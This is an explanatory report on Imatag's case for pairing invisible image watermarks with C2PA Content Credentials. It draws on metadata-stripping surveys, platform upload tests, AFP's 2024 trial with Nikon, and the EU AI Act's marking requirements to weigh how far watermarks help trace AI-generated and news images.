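# Imatag on invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata for tracing AI-generated and news images

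## What does Imatag say about C2PA and watermarks?

Imatag is a French company that sells invisible watermarks for images, which are signals hidden in the pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. Since at least 2018, the company has argued that information attached to an image file is lost too easily to identify the image on its own, and that a watermark should accompany it. In recent years it has applied this argument to the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and the BBC. C2PA publishes an open standard, also called C2PA, for signed records of a media file's origin and edits. The public name for these records is Content Credentials, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, compares them to a nutrition label. Imatag supports the standard and makes its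 money from the watermarks it proposes adding.

### One image, two techniques

Suppose an AI image generator whose maker has adopted C2PA produces a picture of a flooded street. The generator also writes a manifest, a signed C2PA record normally stored in the image file as metadata, the descriptive data kept alongside the pixels. Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues (2025) describe the steps for the European Broadcasting Union in *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*. The software first lists assertions, such as the date, the name of the program, the AI model and a "digital source type" that marks the picture as the output of a trained algorithm. It then applies a cryptographic hash function to the assertions, which turns any data into a short code that changes if the data changes. It bundles these codes into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.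 A certificate included with the signature identifies the signer.

The generator also hashes the picture itself. This hash, called the hard binding, ties the manifest to the exact data of the file. Anyone who receives the file can run a verifier, a program that recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones. If someone has changed the picture or the assertions since the signing, the hashes no longer match.

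A news site then publishes the picture. Its software shrinks the image and saves it as a new file without the manifest. Copying the old manifest across would not have been enough, because the new file contains different data and the hard binding would fail. The site would have to sign a new manifest that refers back to the old one. A reader who downloads the picture gets an image with no record. This is normal on the web today, according to *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a blog post by a self-described fan of the standard, who had great trouble finding even one photo online with its Content Credentials still in place.

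Suppose, though, that the generator had also watermarked the picture. Before signing the file, it changed many pixel values slightly so that together they encode a short string of bits, the payload. The watermark has to come first because changing the pixels after signing would break the hard binding. The news site's software alters the pixels again when it re-encodes the file, but if the watermark is robust enough, a detector can still read the payload from the reader's copy.

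A C2PA manifest can hold a capture location, a thumbnail, a list of edits and links to the manifests of earlier images used to make the current one. A watermark's payload is far too short for that. It can serve as a label whose presence signals that the image came from an AI system (a labelling watermark), or it can hold an identifier that leads to a stored record (a linking watermark). Imatag's proposal for C2PA concerns linking watermarks.

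The link works only if someone has kept a copy of the manifest in an online database called a manifest repository. The reader's software reads the identifier, sends it to the repository and gets the manifest back. C2PA calls a watermark used in this way a soft binding. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using TrustMark with C2PA* describes this kind of lookup for TrustMark, an open-source watermark from Adobe, with the identifier as the database key. A fingerprint can also act as a soft binding. It is a short code that software computes from the image's appearance, without adding anything to the image, and compares with the codes of known images.

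A reader can also conclude less from a watermark than from an intact manifest. The manifest shows that the holder of a particular key signed its statements about this exact file, whereas the watermark shows only that somebody with access to the embedding software marked this picture or one it derives from. Even that holds only if nobody can copy the mark onto a different image, and Hoffmann and colleagues list resistance to such copying among the security properties a watermarking system needs. A manifest recovered through a watermark matches the original file, not the reader's re-encoded copy, so the reader still has to compare the two pictures to see what has changed.

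Neither C2PA metadata nor a watermark shows that what a picture seems to depict is true. A genuine photo of one flood can keep both its manifest and its watermark when someone posts it with a caption about another. Kaye and Dixon (2025) explain in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, that C2PA's process assesses the signer and leaves the reader to judge the signed statements. They mention that the BBC announced a verification process for video that used Content Credentials, then had to correct one of its "verified" videos because a social media user had edited in material from an older, unrelated one. In a white paper, C2PA's technical working group calls the technology "not a cure-all for misinformation" and a complement to fact-checking (C2PA, 2025).

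### The company and its interest

Mathieu Desoubeaux, Imatag's chief executive, has a doctorate and founded the company with three other computer scientists he had met at INRIA, the French national research institute for computer science, according to *Mathieu Desoubeaux* (2021) by CEPIC, a trade association of picture agencies. Imatag dates from 2015 and is based in Rennes. Its clients include large press companies and consumer brands.

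Imatag worked on copyright protection before it turned to AI images and provenance standards. PetaPixel's *Imatag Uses Invisible Watermarks to Protect Your Photos* (2017) describes a service that marks photographers' pictures and then searches the web for copies. Its uses have since expanded. Orange Logic, whose software companies use to manage their image libraries, offers Imatag as an add-on for tracing leaks, documenting unlicensed use, tracking images online, protecting property listings, and authenticating images with a watermark and "C2PA-compatible metadata". To trace leaks, a company can give each recipient of an embargoed product photo a copy with a different identifier in the watermark's payload, so that a copy found online can be matched to the person who received it.

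So work connected with C2PA is one of Imatag's several lines of work, and a fairly late one. Still, Imatag has a clear commercial interest in it, because it will have more customers if news agencies and AI companies come to believe that every manifest needs a watermark as a backup. Imatag probably gains as C2PA spreads, since there are more manifests to recover, and it would lose part of its case for watermarks if websites stopped deleting manifests.

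Imatag's commercial interest in watermarks is a reason to check its factual claims against other people's data, but not to dismiss its argument. Digimarc, an American competitor with the same interest, makes much the same argument, and chaired with Adobe the C2PA task force that standardised the use of watermarks. Agreement from people who don't make their living from watermarks carries more weight. In slides for IPTC, Quinn (2025) calls it "an obvious shortcoming" of C2PA that anyone can strip the signed metadata out of a file, and points to watermarks and fingerprints as ways to recover it. Adobe gives away its own watermarking tool, TrustMark, so the general argument for adding a watermark does not by itself justify buying Imatag's.

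### The argument

Imatag has made its case in pieces, in slides, blog posts and press statements. Put together, it looks like this:

1. Images that circulate online routinely lose their metadata, and a manifest stored in the file goes with it.
2. A watermark in the pixels survives the ordinary handling that removes metadata.
3. A watermark can carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the signed record.

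Imatag concludes that whoever signs an image should also watermark it, so that the watermark can link the image back to its provenance record if the C2PA manifest is lost.

Most of this predates C2PA, which launched in February 2021. In *Secure and Monitor Your Visual Content* (2018), a set of slides from a CEPIC event, Imatag asks how to identify "the 97% web images without metadata" and proposes an invisible watermark identifier that links the pixels to the metadata. This metadata consisted of a picture agency's usual unsigned fields: author, source, licence, title, description and date. The purpose was to find out who was using a photo and whether they had paid for it. When signed manifests arrived, Imatag could keep the same argument and link the identifier to them instead.

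The slides offer only sales material for the second premise. Imatag calls its watermark "extremely robust" and says it resists compression, resizing, cropping, flipping, colour changes, format changes and screen capture, but gives no test results beside the list. Survival is also a matter of degree, since a watermark might survive a light crop but not a heavy one. It helps Imatag that its conclusion requires fairly little. A news agency that wants people to trace its photos mostly has to worry about accidental damage from software, so resistance to routine processing may be enough. But someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph has a motive to attack the watermark or use a generator that never adds one, and the three premises give no reason to expect watermarking to work against that person.

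The third premise is technically true, but it depends on someone running the database. Kaye and Dixon found few external repositories for C2PA records, so many manifests may exist only inside the files. If such a file loses its manifest, an identifier in the pixels can't be used to recover it. Quinn makes the same point about storage and notes that Adobe has its own database.

Imatag's conclusion also doesn't fully follow from its premises, because a fingerprint could restore the link too, without changing the picture. In 2018, when its rivals were services that searched for similar-looking images, Imatag argued in the slides that visual matches need checking, while a watermark leaves "no possible confusion". The argument has some merit. Two photographers standing side by side at a press conference can take nearly the same picture, and a stock photo sold to ten clients is the same picture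 ten times. Comparing appearance can't reliably separate the two photographers' pictures, and can't separate the ten copies at all, but different identifiers can. However, a watermark has to be added before publication, whereas an archive can compute fingerprints for photos published years ago. Imatag's reasoning therefore seems strongest for new images where it matters which copy someone is looking at. It offers little for images already in circulation, and C2PA allows both methods.

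### Statements on the standard

By September 2021, Desoubeaux was presenting the subject as one of misinformation as well as copyright. At a webinar on fake news, he reported on a French Ministry of Culture study of how press publishers use image metadata. Imatag's turn to C2PA is clearest in its blog post *Integrating Watermarking into C2PA Standards*. In its summary of the post, the company calls the integration "indispensable" and describes the aim as "a secure, verifiable link between digital assets and their origins". This fits the argument above and makes the watermark part of the standard rather than a competitor to it. The company also uses the word "guarantee" for authenticity online, which is too strong, because a link to an origin lets people check who vouched for an image and works only for images that someone marked and registered beforehand.

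Imatag's fullest comment on the standard came on 2 October 2025, in a statement that CEPIC reprinted as *Imatag Recognized in World Privacy Forum’s Report on C2PA and Digital Trust* (2025). The company welcomed Kaye and Dixon's review, endorsed its recommendations on privacy and control for creators, and spoke of "the urgency of adopting frameworks like C2PA". It listed watermarking as one of several ways to make provenance metadata durable, alongside embedding the manifest in the file and keeping it in a "side-car", a separate file stored next to the image. This is a more modest position than the one in the blog summary. The statement is also promotional, and closes with an offer of "solutions, consulting, and technical integration".

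Desoubeaux added that being cited in the review "confirms that our approach can make a meaningful difference". The citations support that claim only weakly. Kaye and Dixon cite Imatag in two footnotes, both times using a survey of image metadata it published in 2018 as evidence that platforms strip metadata. Their example of a watermark that can recover a lost manifest is Digimarc's product. The review therefore lends some authority to Imatag's first premise and separately treats watermarks as a workable remedy, but those passages don't assess Imatag's own watermark. Similarly, C2PA's implementation guidance links to a later Imatag survey of news sites in a note on metadata stripping.

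In an interview for people who manage image libraries, published by the French consultancy Activo, the consultant Paul Melcher divides an image's life into creation, retouching and distribution. He discusses how Imatag's watermark complements C2PA metadata, which can be stripped, and describes news agencies and professional photographers as the main beneficiaries. Activo introduces him as a contributor to the trade site DAM News, not as a spokesman for Imatag, but his account matches the one Imatag gives.

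Imatag calls for using watermarks and C2PA metadata together, and its argument depends on both. Without a signed record, a watermark's identifier leads only to whatever the database owner chooses to store, which was roughly the arrangement in 2018. C2PA adds a signature that outsiders can check without taking Imatag's word for it. The news agency Agence France-Presse has since tried out this combination with Imatag and the camera maker Nikon.

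## How often do images lose their provenance metadata?

Imatag bases its argument on the claim that images routinely lose their metadata online, and for several years the company was also the main source of data on this loss. CEPIC's *The Use of Metadata* (2019) lists two Imatag surveys, one from May 2018 and an update on news sites from May 2019. Both predate C2PA, so they measured only older, unsigned kinds of metadata.

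### Imatag's two surveys

*IPTC Photo Metadata Crawler* (Quinn, 2019) quotes the 2018 survey, which found that 85% of over 40 million images from across the web had no metadata and only 3% had copyright information. That sample excluded social media and image databases. Among more than 50,000 images on over 750 editorial websites, 80% had no metadata and 8% had copyright information.

The survey's best-known figure, often misreported, is that 3% of images on the web have credit or copyright information. CEPIC's headline, *Only 3% of images published on the web have credit or copyright* (2018), is correct. In *Who kills our metadata*, the photographer Thierry Secretan claims that the other 97% have no metadata at all, but the survey put that share at 85%. *No Credit On 97% Of Images Newspapers Publish Online* (Pickerell, 2018) applies the figure to newspapers, although 92% of editorial images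 lacked a credit. Imatag made the same mistake as Secretan in its own 2018 slides, which say "97% web images without metadata". The correct figures still support the company's point, though less dramatically.

The accounts also disagree on how many images Imatag examined. CEPIC mentions "hundreds of thousands", while Secretan gives about 120,000 from more than twenty news sites. Secretan is introducing a table of named publishers, so he may be describing a separate sample with more images from fewer sites. That would explain why his number differs from the 50,000 images from 750 sites, but none of the accounts confirms this, and CEPIC's number matches neither figure. The sample Quinn quotes is the safest to cite with the 80% and 8%, because he takes both from Imatag's own presentation.

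For the 2019 survey update, Imatag collected every image wider than 400 pixels from the home page and article pages of each news site, between 1,000 and 7,000 images per site, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026). Spiegel Online had credit metadata on 73% of its images, Le Monde on 55%, and the New York Times on none. C2PA's guidance links to this survey in a note that names the New York Times as one of many publishers "stripping image metadata".

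### IPTC's rerun in 2026

IPTC now repeats the exercise every month in a project called Metawatch, which covers more than 500 news publishers in 122 countries. IPTC maintains the main standard for photo metadata and wants publishers to keep it, so it isn't neutral either, but it doesn't sell watermarks. Its crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each site and checks the lead image of each. For September 2026, IPTC sorted the results using Imatag's definition of a credit:

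| Editorial images | Imatag, 2018 | IPTC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No embedded metadata | 80% | 89.3% |
| Some metadata, but no credit or copyright | 12% | 3.0% |
| Credit or copyright metadata | 8% | 7.7% |

The share of images with a credit has hardly changed in eight years. The rise in images with no metadata is harder to interpret, because the two projects covered different lists of sites. Results also varied widely between publishers. In the November run, 377 of 477 publishers scored zero for the basic credit and caption fields, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), while the German newspaper taz had IPTC metadata on every image sampled.

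IPTC compared results for 19 titles from the 2019 update, which avoids the problem of different publisher lists. However, IPTC counted only lead images, which are the most likely to come from a news agency with their credit intact, whereas Imatag also counted the smaller pictures further down the page. IPTC's method should therefore give higher percentages even if a publisher has changed nothing. Le Monde's rise from 55% to 88% might be partly or wholly due to this difference in sampling.

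USA Today's rise from 0% to 95% is real, because Imatag's 2019 sample must have included lead images too, and they can't have had credits then. The Washington Post fell from 31% to 0% despite the more favourable sample, and IPTC found no metadata of any kind on the Post's images. IPTC also lists a fall for El País, from 4% to 0%, but that means much less, because a site that credits 4% of its photos would have no credits in more than two out of five random samples of 20.

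Some sites also send different files to crawlers than to readers, as IPTC acknowledges, so a zero may not describe what a reader gets.

### Missing is not the same as lost

Neither Imatag nor IPTC saw the images before publication. Quinn says metadata may be missing because the publisher never received any, somebody removed it on purpose, or the publishing software dropped it. Only the last two count as loss.

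When the older fields are missing at publishers that buy photos from agencies, the main reason is probably that they were lost. Secretan describes a set of pictures from South Sudan that the photographer captioned by hand and the agency passed on with the metadata intact. He says news sites then delete it. He also questioned IT directors at publishers that strip metadata, who told him there was hardly any technical reason left to do so. Secretan is not a neutral source, since he recommends Imatag's service in the same article and gives its price, but the IT directors had nothing to gain from admitting this.

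The same reasoning doesn't work for Content Credentials, because most images never had them. In July 2026, IPTC found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22% (*C2PA content credentials*, 2026). Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website, and OpenAI had signed six. Thirteen passed validation, one had an expired certificate, and one failed the hard-binding check because the image data had changed after signing. IPTC reports that by November the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images, or about 40.

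IPTC can't calculate a survival rate from these figures because its crawler fetches only the published files, so it doesn't know how many of the 7,350 images had a manifest when they reached the publisher. If 1% of them did, more than half of the manifests survived, but if 20% did, fewer than 3% survived. The starting share is probably low, since Content Credentials reached the mass consumer market only in 2025 with Google's Pixel 10 phone, according to *C2PA Investigations*. But nobody has measured it, so Metawatch's C2PA counts can't confirm or refute Imatag's premise.

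### Upload tests on social platforms

An upload test avoids this difficulty, because the tester starts with a file known to have the metadata. The method is older than C2PA. IPTC (2016) tried it on 15 social media sites and reported that some of the most popular ones didn't retain copyright and identification data.

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The test used only one clip, but the result is bad for a standard whose steering committee includes Google and Meta.

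Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI content, which is a separate question from whether they keep its metadata. In its first audit, from October 2025, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Its second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

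A missing label doesn't show that the platform deleted the manifest. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In other cases, the platform checks the wrong metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) infers from the March results that Instagram checks an older IPTC field and ignores C2PA, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Meta AI marks its pictures only in the older field, so LinkedIn recognised every picture from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, which fits its score of 67%. Pinterest read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, because the two companies use different versions of the standard. A watermark that points to a manifest would help in these cases only if the platform looked for the watermark.

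Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, checked both whether platforms label AI content and whether they retain its provenance metadata. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded 17 photorealistic images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, making 59 uploads. Fifteen of the 17 files had some machine-readable sign of their AI origin, and nine had a C2PA manifest that a public checker could verify, plus two more from Adobe. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the uploads, or 61%. Instagram did best, with 14 of 17, and X worst, with 7 of 17.

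The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could, checked the files again, and found that most of the original signals were gone. So a platform can read a manifest, label the post, and still provide a copy without the manifest. If someone reposts that copy elsewhere, the next platform will have no manifest to read. TikTok consistently attached its own C2PA data to record its labels, and YouTube did so on some posts, an improvement on the Post's result a year earlier. But a record of TikTok's label doesn't restore the history in the original manifest.

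The surviving signals were those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could read. Google's tool looks for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. This is some of the better evidence for Imatag's second premise, that a watermark can outlast the processing that removes metadata, and it comes from researchers who don't sell watermarks. But the evidence is limited, because only four of the 17 files had a SynthID watermark before the upload and none had Imatag's. The test also used one account over a short period, so the percentages could easily differ with other files or a few months later.

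### Accidental and deliberate loss

All these testers posted intact files in the ordinary way, so they measured routine loss. As with the flooded-street picture, software re-encodes the image without writing a new manifest, so the metadata can disappear without anyone meaning to remove it. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that a screenshot also loses the credentials. Most people who take one probably just want to show a friend something.

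Publishers sometimes remove metadata to protect people. The New York Times told Secretan that it removed metadata for confidentiality, to protect the journalist. *C2PA Investigations* calls stripping metadata "arguably a good default choice" on social media for privacy reasons, and notes that one Leica manifest included the camera's serial number. IPTC doesn't mark publishers down for omitting the place where a photo was taken, because revealing it can endanger sources. In cases like these, the publisher may not want a watermark to lead readers back to the full record.

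Removing a manifest to deceive people is a different problem, and counting missing manifests may not detect it. In an example from C2PA, a man removes the manifest from a journalist's old video of civil unrest, attaches a new one that he has signed himself, and passes the video off as recent. The file he distributes has Content Credentials, but they are misleading.

There is no good estimate of how often people remove provenance signals before posting images. The nearest evidence comes from a second part of the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who examined 500 public posts by hand. Searches for words such as "war" and "police" turned up 43 realistic fakes, and 14 of them (33%) had a platform label, about half the rate in the upload test. Some posters may have removed the signals first, and others may have used tools that never added any. The researchers couldn't tell which because they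 had only the published posts.

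## How can a watermark and Content Credentials work together?

There are two main ways to combine a watermark with Content Credentials. Imatag proposes a linking watermark, which can be used to find the full manifest. OpenAI has instead combined C2PA with a labelling watermark, which gives readers much less information but doesn't require anyone to store a manifest for every image.

### Recovering a manifest through a watermark

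C2PA publishes a procedure for recovering manifests through soft bindings. For the picture of the flooded street, it would work roughly like this:

1. The image generator picks an unused identifier and embeds it in the pixels.
2. It writes and signs a manifest that includes the identifier and the name of the watermarking algorithm.
3. It puts a copy of the manifest in a repository, filed under the identifier.
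4. A reader comes across a copy of the picture without a manifest, and the reader's software detects the watermark and decodes the identifier.
5. The software sends the identifier and the algorithm's name to the repository, gets back a reference to each matching manifest, and downloads the one it needs.
6. The software or the reader checks that the recovered manifest belongs to this picture.

A photographer can also watermark a picture that already has a manifest and sign a second manifest that refers to the first. Hoffmann and colleagues built a demonstration service for this called find-my-c2pa. In their example, a fact-checker uploads a photo of an independence day celebration in Lithuania that has lost its metadata. The service finds the watermark and returns the manifest of the watermarked copy, which leads to the photographer's original signed manifest.

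In step 4, the software can't look up which detector to run, because the algorithm's name is in the missing manifest. The demonstration service tries its detectors one after another until one finds a watermark. The software also has to find the right repository. C2PA suggests that people set their software to query well-known repositories, such as those of large news organisations, or that a shared directory record which repository holds each manifest.

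Step 6 guards against someone copying a watermark from one picture onto another. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the original in the manifest and comparing it with a fingerprint of the reader's copy. This should catch a watermark moved to an unrelated picture. It will be less reliable against a doctored version of the same picture, because fingerprints are meant to tolerate small changes.

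The procedure can also expose a false manifest. The man who put his own manifest on a journalist's old video would be easier to catch if the journalist had watermarked it, because a viewer could use the watermark to find the original manifest and compare the two. But the man could destroy the journalist's watermark, add his own and register a false manifest under it. The viewer would then recover the false manifest and would have to notice that the man, not the journalist, had signed it.

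### How much fits in a watermark?

Watermark payloads usually hold between 40 and 100 bits, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. Even 40 bits can distinguish 2⁴⁰ images, or about 1.1 trillion, which is plenty for a news agency.

A 40-bit watermark payload could hold about five letters of ordinary text, which is far too little for a manifest. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, notes that C2PA metadata often exceeds 10 kilobytes. That is 80,000 bits, or 2,000 times the size of the payload. Even the manifest's reference number can be too long. In Hoffmann and colleagues' example, it is a standard 128-bit identifier, so their database needs a table that matches each short watermark identifier to a manifest.

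Someone also has to track which identifiers are in use. If software chose 40-bit identifiers at random without checking, the chance that two images shared one would reach 50% after about 1.2 million images (1.18 × √(2⁴⁰)). The limit of 1.1 trillion applies only if a central register assigns each number once. Two companies can still use the same number without confusion if their algorithms have different names, which is why the query in step 5 includes the name as well as the identifier.

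### What does a place on C2PA's list mean?

C2PA keeps a list of algorithm names for this purpose. Imatag's watermark, listed as com.imatag.lamark.v1, is the 14th entry and is dated 26 February 2025. Digimarc's watermark and Adobe's TrustMark had been on the list since May 2024. By February 2026 it had 28 entries, 25 of them watermarks and three fingerprints.

An entry gives the algorithm a name that manifests and repositories can use and that other companies' software will recognise. It isn't a mark of quality, because developers ask C2PA to add their own algorithms and the entries contain no test results on how well a watermark survives editing, how hard it is to forge, or how often a detector reports one that isn't there. Imatag's entry lists the algorithm's name and type, the kind of media it works on, a one-line description, the date, an email address and a link to the company's website.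 It doesn't include a detector or the address of a repository, so other companies would probably still need Imatag's help to read its watermarks.

### The AFP test

Agence France-Presse (AFP) tested Imatag's watermark with C2PA during the 2024 US elections. Preparations had started by January, when Nikon (2024) announced that AFP would test Nikon's provenance technology in real newsroom work. Nikon was also developing a watermark that the camera would add, in case someone accidentally deleted the C2PA metadata. The election test, however, used Imatag's watermark, which was added only after editing.

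AFP (2025) and Hoffmann and colleagues describe the same process. Suppose a photographer takes a picture at a campaign rally with a prototype Nikon camera, which signs a manifest at the moment of capture. AFP stores the signed original on a secure server, and an editor works on a copy and writes the caption. Imatag's software then embeds a unique identifier in the edited copy, which AFP sends to its clients.

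Later, a fact-checker finds the picture on social media and uploads it to a verification plug-in that AFP helped to develop. The plug-in gets the identifier from Imatag's detector and uses it to request the original photo and its manifest from AFP's database. The fact-checker looks at the two pictures side by side and decides whether the editing, or any later change, has altered the meaning. AFP compares this to checking a film negative. Leaving the decision to a person seems sensible, since software may not distinguish cropping out a lamp post from cropping out a protester.

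AFP sent out the edited picture without its C2PA metadata. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the metadata may not have mattered for the test, or that the later stages of AFP's workflow may not have supported C2PA. The watermark was therefore the only link between the published picture and the signed record.

This also means the camera's signature covered the original and not the edited copy. Under C2PA's procedure, AFP could have signed another manifest for the edited copy, listing the changes and the watermark's identifier. In the test, the fact-checker could verify the camera's signature on the original, but had to trust AFP's and Imatag's records for the link between the two pictures. That may be acceptable when AFP is vouching for its own photos, but it is weaker than an unbroken chain of signatures.

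AFP's test shows that the combined system can work from camera to fact-checker, but the published accounts don't show how reliably. Neither AFP nor Hoffmann and colleagues report how many photos the agency marked, what share of online copies the detector recognised, or how often it made a false match. Without these figures, the accounts don't support AFP's claims that the test was a large-scale success and that it showed the combination can "guarantee the authenticity of a news photograph".

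The unreported detection rate matters most when the plug-in finds nothing. Either the watermark didn't survive or Imatag never marked the picture, and the fact-checker can't tell which. A blank result is decent evidence that a supposed AFP photo is not one if the detector recognises 99% of AFP's photos in circulation, but much weaker evidence if it recognises only 60%.

According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the system also works only if AFP's database and Imatag's detector are online, and if attackers cannot forge the watermark, extract the camera's signing key or trick the camera into signing a false picture. Nikon later had trouble with the camera requirements.

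### How much can the watermark add?

A hypothetical calculation shows which parts of the system matter most. Let *m* be the probability that the metadata survives, *w* the probability that the watermark survives, and *r* the probability that the lookup succeeds, meaning that the repository is online and has the manifest. If these are independent, a reader can get the record with probability

*m* + (1 − *m*)*wr*

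The first term covers images that still have their manifest. The second covers images that have lost it but have a readable watermark and a working lookup. Suppose only 10% of images keep their metadata, 95% keep their watermark, and 90% of lookups succeed. The result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.87. Without the watermark it would be 0.1.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the lookup. If few publishers keep a public repository and *r* is only 0.2, the total falls to 0.27, even with an equally robust watermark. Improving the watermark to raise *w* from 0.95 to 1 would then add less than one percentage point. This is a problem for Imatag's proposal as long as repositories remain as scarce as Kaye and Dixon found.

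The watermark also adds less as metadata handling improves. If 90% of images kept their manifests, the watermark would raise the total only from 0.9 to about 0.99. Even that is probably too high, because it treats metadata loss and watermark loss as independent. Images that lose their metadata have gone through more processing, which is also harder on watermarks. In the extreme case, every image that lost its watermark would also have lost its metadata. With *w* still at 0.95 overall, only half of the images without metadata would then have a readable watermark, and the total would be 0.945. When only 10% of images keep their metadata, this correction barely changes the total, which stays close to 0.87.

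In its test, AFP left the metadata out of the distributed copies, so *m* was zero and the formula reduces to *wr*. AFP hasn't published a figure for *w* or *r*.

### AI companies and labelling watermarks

OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to its images since 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface would also have Google's SynthID watermark. Its reasons, given in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), are much the same as Imatag's.

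OpenAI's system works differently once the metadata is gone. Its public checker looks for both a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark. An example in OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows that if the checker finds a valid manifest, it can report details such as the signer, the model and the time of creation. If only the watermark is left, the checker can report that the image came from OpenAI's tools, but it has no stored manifest to fetch. SynthID also isn't among the 28 entries on C2PA's list, which fits its use as a label rather than a soft binding.

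The label may be enough for most people, who want to know whether a suspicious picture is AI-generated, but it doesn't show later edits or the original caption. A negative result isn't informative, because the checker covers only OpenAI's output and both signals can be lost. OpenAI says the checker also doesn't identify who made the picture.

The watermark in Microsoft's Paint and Photos marks a picture as AI output, but it could also link the picture to a record. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, took the two programs apart and found that they first send the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation, even when they generate the picture on the user's own computer. The server returns a unique identifier with the approved prompt, and the program embeds the identifier in the pixels. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your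 Personal ID Tag* (2026) reports that the same identifier appears in the file's Content Credentials, and warns that it could lead back to the user. That would require Microsoft to keep a record of who received which identifier. A label shared by every image avoids this privacy risk.

On 2 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral announced its own combination of a watermark and signed C2PA metadata. Its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes the two as independent marks, so that one can remain if the other fails. Both are always on in Mistral's assistant, Vibe, but off by default for developers who use its programming interface or its Studio platform, since they may want to add their own marks.

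Mistral's watermark is a statistical pattern in the tokens, the small units of text or sound that its models generate. KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026) explains that the watermark covers text and speech, while an outside supplier generates and marks Vibe's images. Mistral's announcement therefore supports the general idea of using two marks, but provides no evidence about watermarks in pixels.

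### What does EU law require?

KIberblick points out that Mistral's timing was no coincidence. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't require C2PA, a watermark or any particular number of techniques.

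The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a guide to the code of the same name, explains that systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply. That transition period is over, and providers that fail to comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

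The call for several techniques comes from the code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the Act, and signing it is voluntary. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, the code requires signatories to use at least two layers of machine-readable marking where necessary, because no single technique can currently meet all of the Act's requirements.

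The relevant measure, quoted in IPTC (2026), pairs digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprinting or logging, which needs a database, is optional. The measure doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology meets the criteria for the metadata. That may be too strong, because Fritz describes a simpler alternative called SEAL, which signs a file's existing metadata and uses the internet's domain name system to publish the keys for checking the signature.

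Fritz also recommends that providers add a signed manifest and an invisible watermark wherever feasible, with the watermark as a backup, and that platforms check for both. The Commission paid for the study, but his recommendations are not its official position.

This supports Imatag's general argument that metadata shouldn't work alone, but it gives less support to linking watermarks. As Fritz notes, Article 50 covers only whether content is AI-generated. A label can show that without an identifier or a repository, so an AI company can follow the code's two-layer approach without building the system Imatag proposes. The marking duty also doesn't apply to ordinary news photographs, so AFP would need its own reasons to keep watermarking them.

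These decisions also don't show that Imatag persuaded anyone. OpenAI chose Google's watermark, Mistral developed its own, and neither company mentions Imatag in its announcement. Anyone who notices that uploading a file has removed its metadata could reach the same conclusion independently.

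## What do C2PA's supporters and independent researchers answer?

C2PA's supporters accept much of Imatag's case. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes metadata loss as common and recommends watermarks to make credentials last. The initiative, a community Adobe founded in 2019 to promote provenance technology, uses the term "durable" Content Credentials for a manifest backed up by a watermark, a fingerprint or both. The disagreement is mostly about how much a recovered manifest can prove.

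### Should platforms keep the metadata instead?

The supporters' other remedy is to stop losing manifests. IPTC (2026) tells publishers they can set most content delivery networks, the services that send a site's images to readers, to preserve metadata. Publishers also have to sign every resized copy. For losses they can't prevent, such as those that happen after someone copies an image to another site, IPTC recommends watermarks or fingerprints.

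From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large social platforms to detect standard provenance data and to keep it where technically feasible, according to Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication*.

Imatag could reply that publishers need something that works now. The best example comes from its competitor Digimarc. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks* is an interview with Digimarc's Dom Guinard, who co-chairs C2PA's watermarking task force. The embassy was interested in C2PA, but most Guineans saw its pictures on Facebook, which strips the credentials. Digimarc's watermark allowed the embassy's checking page to recover those credentials. Users still have to download a picture and upload it to that page, and Guinard wants browsers and social networks to do the lookup instead, so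 a watermark doesn't remove the need for platforms to cooperate. The interview mentions favourable comments but gives no figures on use.

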